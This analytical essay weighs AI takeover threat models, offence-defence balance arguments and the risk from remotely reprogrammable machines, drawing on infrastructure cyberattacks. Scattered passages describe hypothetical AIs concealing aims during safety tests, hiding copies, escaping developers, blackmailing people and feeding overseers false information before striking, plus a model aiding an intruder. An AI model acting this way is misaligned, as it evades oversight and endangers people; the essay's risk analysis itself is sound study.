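In an essay on whether friendly AI could hold off a hostile one, otto.barten and Sammy Martin (2025) describe two ways an AI might try to take over the world. In the slower one, the AI becomes part of the economy and perhaps the armed forces, conceals its aims, gains control of factories and robots, and then strikes. In the other, which they call a "blitz", the AI attacks during or soon after its development, before it has gained such a position.

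A blitz would rely on technology that people had already built. The AI might attack power, finance and communications at the same time, interfere with nuclear reactors, direct people to make known pathogens, or blackmail people into working for it. Such an attack would be unlikely to succeed, but Barten and Martin think an AI might try it anyway if it expected its developers to replace it within months or overestimated its chances.

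Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers, hoping that each will stop some of the attacks that the others miss. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because an attack gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Barten and Martin argue that the model fails if victory in one domain is enough for a takeover, since an attacker then needs to win in only one such domain to defeat the whole defence. They call this the "single domain theorem". For example, an AI might escape from its developers, persuade someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon, and threaten to fire again unless people obeyed. If that were enough for a takeover, good defences against pathogens or propaganda would not prevent it.

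The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is hard to establish which domains are sufficient. An attacker might beat every defender of a country's electricity grid and still not rule the country. Sufficiency also depends on the outcome in question. Firing one weapon and threatening to fire another might make governments obey, but it would leave nearly everybody alive.

Barten and Martin also rate the present balance in several domains:

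| Domain | Their rating of the present balance | What they are most unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Whether people can detect new pathogens faster than others create them |
| Cyber | Moderately favours offence | How quickly people find unknown flaws and adopt defences |
| Information aimed at whole populations | Unclear, perhaps favours offence | Whether true claims prevail over false ones |
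| Information aimed at one person | Unclear, depends on context | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical defence | Depends on context | How fast sensors and responders are, and what new weapons appear |
| Economic niches, which friendly AI could occupy to keep resources from a hostile one | Uncertain | How many resources an AI needs for a takeover |

Barten and Martin describe the ratings as speculative and give no measurements behind them. Replying to a reader, Barten confirmed that they had used AI to write parts of the essay. The rating for biology has some outside support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found that biosecurity favours offence and suggested that AI might increase the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more pessimistic than Barten and Martin, because it says attackers have the advantage in infrastructure too. The two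 views can be consistent, since a power station may be easy to hack into but hard to destroy.

Barten and Martin think the law puts defenders at a disadvantage. A defensive AI acts for an owner who is liable for what it does, while a hostile AI can copy itself onto servers it has hacked, steal money and pay people to help. They consider several forms a defensive AI could take. If it acted as a private security company, it would have few rights outside its clients' own systems. If it acted as a police force, it could act only on its own territory and only once someone had broken a law, so it would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion. An AI acting as an army or a secret service could reach further but might start a war. An AI that took over the functions of the state would have the widest powers, but people would then have to worry about controlling it.

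This handicap is real but easy to exaggerate. Human criminals can ignore the law too, but having to hide puts them at a considerable disadvantage. Barten and Martin acknowledge that a defensive AI might have lawful access to money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. Legislatures could also widen its powers in advance, although Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might themselves be dangerous. Legal limits would hinder defenders most in a very fast attack, when they might have no time to get permission.

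### How many routes, and how many steps

The single-domain argument focuses on how many routes a defender has to guard. Suppose there are five, and the defender has a 95 per cent chance of holding each, independently of the others. The chance of holding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the defence would fail on at least one route almost one time in four.

But whichever route an attacker takes, it usually has to complete a series of steps. Barten and Martin illustrate this with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7. It passes its developers' safety tests while concealing its aims, hides copies of itself in other systems, and exploits minor flaws to get into the controllers of partner warehouses. Security software then detects unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitor detects the AI's heavy use of computing power, and the operators disconnect it.

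Suppose that each of the five routes requires 12 steps to succeed and that all the steps are independent. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the attacker has a 28 per cent chance of completing any given route (0.9¹²) and about an 81 per cent chance of completing at least one of the five (1 − (1 − 0.9¹²)⁵). If each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, those chances fall to 1.4 per cent and about 7 per cent.

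| Chance that each step succeeds | One particular route of 12 steps | At least one of five routes, 12 steps each | At least one of five routes, 8 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 7% | 26% |
| 80% | 7% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 28% | 81% | 94% |

The last column illustrates why existing machines could matter. If seizing machines already in place, instead of building weapons, removed four of 12 steps, an attacker who succeeds at 70 per cent of steps would have a 26 per cent chance of completing a route, up from 7 per cent. Defenders can also add steps. The physical key on a controller, for instance, forces a remote attacker to find someone to turn it.

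Nobody has measured these probabilities for a catastrophe, so the table shows only how sensitive the answer is to them. The calculation has to include both the attacker's possible routes and the steps each one requires. People who stress that the attacker needs only one route tend to forget the steps, while people who list the many things an attacker must get right tend to forget that it may have other routes.

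### When failures are not independent

The steps are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who is good at one is probably good at others. Suppose we don't know how capable a future AI will be, and think it equally likely to succeed at 95 per cent of steps or at 45 per cent. The average is still 70 per cent, but the chance that it completes at least one of five 12-step routes is 49 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if we knew its success rate was 70 per cent. Nearly all of the 49 per cent comes from the case where the AI is very capable. Multiplying the average chances of success for twelve steps can therefore make a catastrophe look much less likely than it is, if the chances are all uncertain for the same reason.

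Defences can also fail together. Lohn lists common-mode failures among the features of the internet. In these failures, many systems fail at once because they share a part, a supplier or a flaw. One example is the flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs used to record events. If three layers of defence each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through. If all three rely on the same flawed component, they may all miss the same attacks, and one in ten gets through.

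Correlation between failures on separate routes can help or harm the defender. In the earlier example, the defence on each of five routes holds 95 per cent of the time. The chance that all five hold is 77 per cent if they are independent and 95 per cent if they always hold or fail together, so correlation helps the defender when a single open route is enough to cause the harm. Correlation hurts the defender if people could survive the failure of any four systems and would die only if all five failed at once. Independent failures would then cause the disaster about once in three million cases (0.05⁵), and fully correlated failures would cause it once in twenty. Extinction may be more like this second kind of harm, because survivors of one failure can rely on the systems that still work.

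Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each attempt has a 7 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. Bostrom notes that as more actors become able to take some action on their own, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty. For the same reason, he expects that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the danger from Type 1 technologies by far less than half, perhaps by 5 or 10 per cent.

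That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. The 7 per cent might instead be our estimate of the chance that the attack can work at all. In that case, ten attempts would still have a 7 per cent chance of success, because they would all succeed or all fail for the same reason. Defenders can also learn from visible failures what to repair, and attackers can learn what to change. If a rogue AI's first attempt failed, it might not get a second if people recognised what had happened and could still shut it down.

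### Tabarrok's case that the balance rarely changes

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds few historical signs that new technology often gives attackers a large advantage. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a terrorist's phone now has more computing power than IBM had ever produced at that time. Yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large share of the internet's economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

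Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance between offence and defence is stable because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and threatens the same people. He expects AI to change the world greatly, as the industrial revolution did, but not by enabling small groups to destroy countries. He argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts otherwise.

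A related explanation is that defenders adjust what they spend. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. To protect its carriers, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than they do. The more a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on stopping it. This requires that a countermeasure exists and that the victims foresee the threat. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that how much companies can benefit from better technology depends on whether they invest in defence.

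Other writers dispute that the balance has been stable. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, cited castles, cannon and the machine guns of the First World War as examples of shifts. A 2021 article from the US National Defense University Press also finds that the balance has shifted constantly. Stewart concluded that Tabarrok had shown only that these shifts don't determine how often people fight or how many die, but that is disputed too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that, for changes in military technology and organisation, history suggests the reverse of the conventional view that war is more likely when offence has the advantage.

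Readers on the forum LessWrong, where Tabarrok also published *The offense defense balance rarely changes*, raised a subtler objection to the evidence from computing. People avoid building what they can't protect, so the share of things that attackers destroy can stay constant even when the balance changes. In the Second World War, elite government teams tried to break each other's codes, and it was uncertain who would win. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption probably no government can break. That is a huge shift towards defence, and online commerce depends on it. Without it, people would have put much less of value online, and attacks would still have endangered only a small part of the internet.

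The graph of war deaths has a similar weakness. Its scale is logarithmic, so a line that looks fairly level includes swings from roughly one to 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people. The First World War was one of the peaks even though defence had the advantage. Several readers thought the figures mostly reflect how many losses a nation will accept before it gives up.

If the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, it may also rarely shift in the defender's favour, so its stability is reassuring only if the existing balance is safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete by intercepting them. Despite heavy investment, an impenetrable defence proved unfeasible and offence remained dominant.

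### O'Keefe's replies

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees that the question is important and that many people discuss it too loosely. He replies first that war deaths don't measure the balance, which is a relationship between two particular sides, and that changes in territory might be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 per cent. This suggests that the strongest powers have gained territory over the long run.

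O'Keefe then argues that a temporary advantage may be enough. History contains many examples of one society conquering or wiping out another, and the losers gained nothing if their conquerors later became vulnerable. An attacker who expects its advantage to fade even has a reason to strike quickly. O'Keefe's concern is that an AI could hold an advantage long enough to take power permanently, and a graph that returns to its average over centuries can't rule this out. But his reply doesn't show that an AI could obtain such an advantage or keep control afterwards.

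O'Keefe next responds to the idea that attackers must also defend themselves. People depend on air, food and water in ways that an AI does not. In his crude example, an AI makes the atmosphere unbreathable. Humans would have to spend enormous sums on sealed living spaces, while the AI might need little protection from its own weapon. Tabarrok's mechanism depends on attackers fearing that others will copy their inventions, but copying this weapon would not help the victims.

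O'Keefe's point holds only for an AI that no longer needs human workers for its electricity and repairs. Some of Tabarrok's readers answered that a superintelligent AI might build its own means of support faster than anyone expects, or might not care about surviving. Either would restore the point, but each adds an assumption about the AI. Human attackers who don't want to survive already have no need to defend themselves. Wei Dai noted in a comment on Tabarrok's essay that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen isn't also a defender.

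O'Keefe originally had a fourth reply, that the most destructive conflicts had become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 had killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several per century did afterwards. Vasco Grilo objected that war deaths vary so much that a few extreme cases can't establish a trend. He cited a 2018 analysis by Clauset, which found that even the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Three months later O'Keefe wrote that Grilo had moved him away from this argument. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of O'Keefe's essay, suggested that the pattern reflected how much of the world each war involved. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the local population but barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

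### What history can reveal about an event with no precedent

Grilo used deaths in wars from 1816 to 2014 to estimate the yearly chance that a war would cause human extinction, and got about six in a hundred trillion. He warned that the figure could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. It extrapolates from wars whose participants mostly hoped to live in the world they were fighting over. The commentator gwern made a similar point about weapons that nobody has built. In his view, scientists don't seriously doubt that a state could make vastly larger nuclear bombs, or bombs designed to poison wide areas with radiation. These weapons are missing from the statistics because no ordinary government has a use for them, and fewer than ten or so governments have been able to make that choice. Their absence is evidence of those governments' motives, but very little evidence of what is physically possible.

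Survival so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. Even if the yearly risk of extinction were as high as 1 per cent, humanity would have a 45 per cent chance of surviving eighty years, about the time since the first nuclear weapons. And because nobody would be left to record an extinction, anyone who looks back on history will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so the absence of attacks that killed millions is better evidence of low risk than the absence of extinction.

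I would therefore give Tabarrok's record most weight where the attackers resemble those of the past.

Criminals, terrorists and states with AI tools still have human motives, and defenders have often had time to adapt to them. The record is much weaker evidence about an AI that can act faster than people can respond. A reader called finm suggested to Tabarrok that defenders may always need some fixed time to repair a flaw, a delay that matters little when attacks are slow but could be decisive when they are fast.

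Forecasts of a coming shift also deserve caution, because attempts to predict changes in the balance have often failed, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence website. Researchers can learn more from past attacks by studying single steps: how often intruders reach a plant's controls, how many of those intruders damage it, and how long the owners take to restore service. These figures could replace some of the guesses in the calculation of routes and steps, though an AI more capable than any past attacker might succeed more often.

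## The argument from reprogrammable machines

The argument that existing machines add to the risk of human extinction has five premises:

1. Computers control many of the machines that can do physical harm.
2. Someone far away can change how these machines behave by giving them new software.
3. Many of the machines share software, suppliers or update channels, so one intrusion can reach a large number of them.
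4. Advanced AI could gain this access faster than defenders could close it off.
5. Control of the machines, alone or combined with other means, could lead to the death of every human being.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Researchers can test the first three against counts of machines and records of past attacks. The next two sections examine whether AI could outpace defenders and whether seized machines could cause extinction.

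### The same AI without machines to seize

The argument is a comparison of two worlds that contain the same hostile AI, running on the same computers. In our world, cars, pumps, robots and factory controllers accept new software. In the comparison world, the manufacturer fixes each machine's behaviour, and changing it means opening the machine and replacing parts. To get machines that served its purposes there, the AI would have to build its own, and people might notice long before the first one was ready. In our world, it might take over machines already working and in position.

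Reprogrammable machines increase the risk by the difference between the chance of extinction in our world and the chance in a world without them. If, for illustration, those chances were 3 per cent and 2 per cent, the machines would add one percentage point, and the other two would come from dangers that exist without them. In either world, for example, an AI might deceive laboratory workers into making a pathogen. A scenario in which it releases a pathogen and also seizes a million robots supports the argument only to the extent that the robots make the pathogen more likely to kill everyone.

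Fixed machines would have drawbacks for defenders too. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous flaw couldn't send out a patch. It would have to replace a part in every machine it had sold, and attackers could exploit the flaw until it did. The comparison isolates one cause of risk, and doesn't imply that such a world would be desirable.

### From a relay to a humanoid robot

Machines differ in how easily someone can change their behaviour, and in how much harm the change could do:

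| Machine | What it takes to change its behaviour | What a hostile change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical relay in a lift | Someone has to rewire it by hand | Make one lift work wrongly |
| Fixed-function chip that governs a motor's speed | Someone has to replace the chip | Run one motor at the wrong speed |
| Programmable controller in a factory | Someone loads a new program, through a cable or a network | Anything the connected machinery can do, from stopping a conveyor to ruining a boiler |
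| Car that its maker updates over the air | The maker sends new code to every car of that model | Disable or misdirect many cars at once |
| Humanoid robot | The maker or owner loads new software, or sometimes just gives a new instruction | Many of the things a person could do in the same place, within the robot's strength, skill and battery life |

The relay involves no computer. The chip does compute, but its one calculation is built into its circuits, so it satisfies the first premise and fails the second. However, if the chip receives its target speed over a network, whoever sends the target controls the speed. The second premise is therefore slightly too narrow, because an attacker may be able to do harm with commands in a machine's normal range, without changing its software.

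The danger from the factory controller depends almost entirely on what it is connected to. The same model might run a bottling line in one building and a chlorine store in another. Industrial robots belong at about this level. The international standard defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". But the definition doesn't require that the robot be accessible from outside the factory, and a welding arm bolted to the floor can't move elsewhere even if someone reprograms it.

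The updatable car differs from the controller mainly in its update channel. A channel that lets the maker repair a braking fault in a million cars overnight could also introduce one, and an intruder who gained control of it would not have to break into each car separately.

New software can change which job a humanoid robot does as well as how it does it. A robot that folds laundry could in principle turn a valve or open a door. Current models are often too clumsy for much of this, although *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, describes companies moving beyond prototypes and using humanoids in warehouses and factories.

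### RAND's warning about robots

Vermeer and colleagues, writing for RAND, apply the argument to robots, among which they include self-driving cars and drones as well as household and business machines. They compare robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be an AI system. An adversary might hack a robot's digital controls, and the more capable the robot is, the more a hijacker can do with it. They suggest that AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), might find and exploit a flaw common to many robots. It could also let the captured robots use some judgement in carrying out hostile instructions, so that nobody would have to steer each one.

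Vermeer and colleagues describe a hijacked robot as an insider threat, because it is already in the home, office or warehouse where it can do harm. A lone criminal might use one to stalk or assault someone at little personal risk. Organised groups might use many of them for a campaign of terror. The paper attributes general warfare only to hostile states or to an AI that nobody controls, and its chart of threats lists no catastrophic outcome for individuals acting alone.

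The main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks, while other self-driving vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. About a million people who live or work nearby are at direct risk from blast, fire or chemicals. The United States loses a significant part of its capacity to refine and distribute petroleum, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs might be slow, because robots could by then have replaced many of the workers who knew how to do them.

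This would be a national disaster, but far from extinction. Somebody would also have to obtain and load the explosives, which the robots can't do, and this involves the suspicious purchases and accomplices that seizing existing machines was supposed to avoid. The example also assumes self-driving locomotives, but American freight trains still generally have crews. It is better evidence that robots could help with a large conventional attack than that they could replace one.

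The paper's best-known claim is often repeated without its qualifications. Vermeer and colleagues call it a "possibility" that millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They say that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and that researchers have yet to solve many of the problems in building AI that can run many kinds of robot. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could contain those risks if properly applied. The worst cases involve robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an advanced model. They say a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also think people can still change robot designs cheaply, before large numbers are in use.

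The weakest part of the case is Vermeer and colleagues' inference that officials will be overwhelmed because robots and AI users far outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce. Governments don't need one official per robot, just as they don't need one police officer per car. The number of robots a single intrusion could reach matters much more.

An earlier version of the argument, from 2023, was modelled on Stuxnet rather than Skynet, the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In this version, an AI would need no miraculous inventions, because ordinary drones, pathogens, robots and cyberattacks would be enough. In its main scenario, an AI secretly gains control of the leading AI companies and helps people automate their economies and armies. It then shows them false information, as Stuxnet did to the technicians in Iran, until it is ready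 to attack. The hardest step is automating the economy, since the AI needs working power stations and factories after the people are gone.

Unlike RAND's scenario, that one needs machines that mostly don't exist yet, and people build them willingly because they are useful. It therefore supports claims about the technology of some future decade more than claims about today's. One objection was that an AI would still need robot factories, armed drones or laboratories to do the killing, so keeping these under human control might prevent it even if the AI were very intelligent. Defenders can answer that the AI would deceive the people who were supposed to be in control.

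### How many machines there are

The world had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation by the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year. China already had more than 2 million in 2024, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). Suppliers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 per cent more than in 2024, and 117,000 of these were for transport and logistics.

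Counts of the other machines are rougher. Market forecasts made in 2023 estimated that there were about 190 million internet-connected cars, rising to over 360 million by 2027. Many of these use the connection only for maps, music or emergency calls, and cannot receive updates to their steering or brakes. Nobody has a reliable world total for drones. The United States has roughly 800,000 on its register. Ukraine has said that its factories can make several million a year, but most of these fly only once, so the number of military drones in existence at any time is hard to estimate from production figures.

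These numbers are strong evidence that computers control a great many machines, including many that can kill someone, but they are a poor guide to how much harm the machines could do together. Most industrial robots can't leave their stations, and many work behind fences that keep people out of reach. The IFR's worldwide average is 152 robots per 10,000 factory employees, or about one for every 66. A single chemical plant might endanger more people than all the robot vacuum cleaners in a country. A better count would cover machines that hold large amounts of energy or poison, or that many people depend on, and would record how many of them an outsider could gain access to. No such count is available for the whole world.

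### What outsiders have already done

The events below are some of the best-documented cases from before 2025. The Jeep recall followed a demonstration by security researchers, not an attack, and the 2024 failure was a mistake by CrowdStrike, a security software company. TechTarget's *News brief* describes Stuxnet as the first confirmed cyberattack designed to damage critical infrastructure. The figure for the 2015 Ukrainian blackout comes from ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

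| Event | How much it reached | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, in use by 2009 | One uranium enrichment plant | It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, by an outside estimate | Iran replaced them within months |
| Jeep recall, United States, 2015 | The maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of one | The test car lost power on a motorway | Owners or dealers had to install the repair in each car |
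| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Three regional power companies | About 250,000 people lost electricity | One to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | One substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost electricity | About an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | The safety system of one petrochemical plant | The plant shut down twice, with no explosion | The plant resumed work |
| Viasat, Europe, 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | Customers went offline, and 5,800 German wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept generating | Weeks for many customers, who needed new modems |
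| CrowdStrike error, worldwide, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment | Hours to days, because staff had to repair many computers by hand |

Stuxnet and the Jeep demonstration show that outsiders can make some machines behave in ways their owners didn't intend. Triton is disturbing because the intruders reached the equipment that is supposed to shut a plant down before it explodes, although in the end that equipment only shut the plant down.

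More recent attacks have hit many sites at once. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Their only aim was destruction, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the plant, security software blocked the destructive program, and customers kept their heating. SecurityWeek reports that some of the control devices were permanently damaged, so an attacker using software alone can still damage equipment badly enough that it needs replacing.

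The attack also reached a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the plant's steam turbine and water treatment stopped, which briefly interrupted heat and power production but left customers' heating on. Staff began restoring systems about two hours later, while the intruders were still active, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

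Accounts differ on how close the attacks came to causing a blackout in Poland. A senior minister said they came very close to causing one for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska accepts that the intruders could have interrupted generation at the wind and solar farms, but cites analyses that found the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. The minister may have been thinking of the large heat and power plant, where the defence depended on one piece of software working. For the wind and solar farms, the engineering analyses are better evidence than the minister's remark.

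In late July 2026 a coordinated cyberattack struck American waterworks. In the first official count, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said attackers had targeted more than 100 systems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). Officials suspected hackers with links to Iran, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped. Residents drew on a storage tank, and workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

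Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reported that a small British power plant was offline for four days that month, with no noticeable effect on the national supply. An outage that is trivial for a country can still take the plant's owner days to fix.

These cases support the premise about remote control for many machines, but not all. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* argues that plants need some route by which their own engineers can change the controllers, and that an intruder who takes over an engineer's computer may be able to use the same route. The article also discusses an April 2026 warning from US agencies about Iranian-affiliated attacks on controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. In it, the agencies reported disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical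 failure. Controllers are much harder to attack if they have no outside connection or accept new code only when somebody turns a key. The proportion of the world's dangerous machines with such protection is unknown.

### How far one intrusion can spread

Shared parts and suppliers are common. TechTarget reports that Itron, which makes smart meters, serves more than 7,700 utilities in 100 countries and found an intruder on its network in April 2026. The company saw no disruption to its operations and no access to customers' data. An attacker could reach thousands of utilities through a supplier like this, but breaking into its office network wouldn't necessarily give them control of the equipment it has sold.

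The attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 went further. Someone tampered with the controllers that regulate refrigerators and freezers, causing them to heat up overnight. The attack affected 700 shops from several chains and equipment from more than one manufacturer, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. AFP's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) quotes one of them, the Danish company Danfoss, as saying that most of its affected equipment was old and no longer received updates. Some units stayed at 50°C for about six hours, and a few caught fire, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* (2026), which cites Reuters. The head of one chain thought nationwide losses might reach tens of millions of euros.

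The physical damage was widespread but easy to fix. One shop manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day, though he threw away €3,000 worth of food and expected restocking to take nearly a week. France didn't go hungry, because other shops and warehouses still had food. An attack on every refrigerated warehouse in Europe, repeated whenever owners restarted the equipment, would be much more serious, but nobody has shown that it is feasible.

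Robots can share flaws in the same way. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several models of walking and humanoid robot from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. A nearby attacker could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within radio range. This is direct evidence for RAND's worry that one flaw might affect many robots, although the researchers published it as a warning and hurt nobody. Radio range would also limit the spread, since a robot with no others nearby could not pass on the infection.

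The cases that reached the most machines only stopped them from working. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers, and the Viasat attack disabled tens of thousands of modems. Stuxnet made machinery destroy itself in a precise way, but at a single plant whose equipment its creators had studied closely. Stopping many machines is easier than controlling them because almost any sufficiently bad code will stop a computer, while useful control requires code suited to each type of machine and its surroundings.

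The French attack falls between these. It reached hundreds of sites and made the equipment do something harmful, but only by triggering defrosting, a function the refrigerators already had. Attackers can cause physical damage at many sites when the machines share a built-in function that is harmful at the wrong time. A fleet of identical self-driving cars would offer much more scope for this than refrigerators, and a fleet of capable humanoids would offer more still. The evidence therefore supports the premise about shared software well for attacks that stop machines, but it is still thin for attacks that turn large numbers of machines into useful tools.

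### Why the damage has been small so far

Attacks with physical effects remain rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, a company that sells protection against them, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The true figure may be higher, because owners can mistake an attack for an accident. The operators of the smaller Polish plant initially blamed a contractor's error, and investigators discovered the attack only because they followed up a report that nobody had treated as urgent.

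The largest attacks have also reached only a small fraction of their potential targets. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the 100 reached in 2026 were about one in 1,500. This is partly because waterworks differ in age, equipment and layout, and an attacker has to find the ones that use a familiar controller and have left it exposed. In 2023 a group with links to Iran attacked controllers from a single Israeli manufacturer. Bloomberg's *Iranian-Linked Hacks Expose Failure to Safeguard US Water System* (2023) reported that ten or more water-related operations were affected, with no loss of supply or water quality. The 2026 attack reached about ten times as many and stopped some pumps. Two events are too few to establish a trend, but Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security company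 Dragos, told NPR that he couldn't recall another case with so many targets at once and real effects on operations.

Variety protects people less when different systems depend on the same thing. A hundred towns with different pumps may all buy electricity from the same grid. Braham's waterworks was also protected by a storage tank, a pump that people could run by hand and workers who knew how to run it. Most towns with their own staff could run their pumps by hand at the same time, so a larger attack wouldn't necessarily slow each town's recovery. Recovery would be much slower where one contractor looked after fifty sites, or where the last person who could work the pump by hand had retired.

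Preparation has often taken a long time. Investigators found signs of intruders at the larger Polish plant from March 2025, about nine months before the attack, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same people were responsible for all the activity. Stuxnet's makers had to tailor it to the machinery of one plant. If every target needed months of work by skilled people, an attack on thousands of different sites would be beyond any existing organisation. But The Record reports that the attackers spent only 11 days inside the smaller Polish plant before they struck. Some saboteurs also have little skill. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes volunteers whom Russia coordinates against utilities in 20 NATO countries.

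Not knowing how the machinery works has held attackers back more than lack of access to it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reviews roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky listed for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached any machinery. In one, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The makers of a program aimed at Israeli waterworks had left out much of what it needed to do damage, and an error made it delete itself before it did anything.

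Automated probing is much more common than sabotage. In autumn 2025, the network company Cato Networks saw probes reach more than 14,000 addresses in 70 countries. Nearly all the probes only read information from the equipment, and every attempt to change a setting came from a single machine. Counts of "attacks" in security reports can therefore overstate how often anyone tries to move a valve or a motor.

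The attackers' motives have also limited the damage. TechTarget quotes an analyst who says that criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for their business, while states have to consider how the victim will respond. A rogue AI might not show the same restraint. But restraint doesn't explain every case of limited damage. The attackers in Poland intended to destroy equipment in the middle of winter, and the heating stayed on because security software stopped them at the larger plant and staff responded quickly at the smaller one.

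The past is therefore more reassuring about attackers who lack engineering knowledge than about those who have it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used AI models to attack government bodies in Mexico. One model identified a connection between a water utility's network and its machinery that the intruder hadn't known about. The attempt to get through that connection failed, but the model had supplied some of the knowledge that attackers have usually lacked.

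## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

The Mexican case falls well short of the argument's fourth premise, which is that advanced AI could gain access to machines faster than defenders could close it off. Defenders also have AI, and they can use a model that finds ways into a program to learn what to repair. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might affect each. He concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer. It helps to look separately at how people find flaws, write repairs, and get those repairs onto machines.

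### Finding a flaw, writing a patch and installing it

Before a flaw becomes harmless, somebody has to find it and write and test a patch, and every owner has to install the patch on every affected device. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. AI can speed up the search, because a model can read a program and repeatedly guess where it is weak and test the guess. It can speed up writing the patch for much the same reasons. Installation is harder to speed up. A factory may have to stop production, which for a chemical plant can mean waiting for an annual shutdown that AI can't bring forward. A technician may also have to drive to a remote site, and engineers have to check that the new code doesn't disrupt the process.

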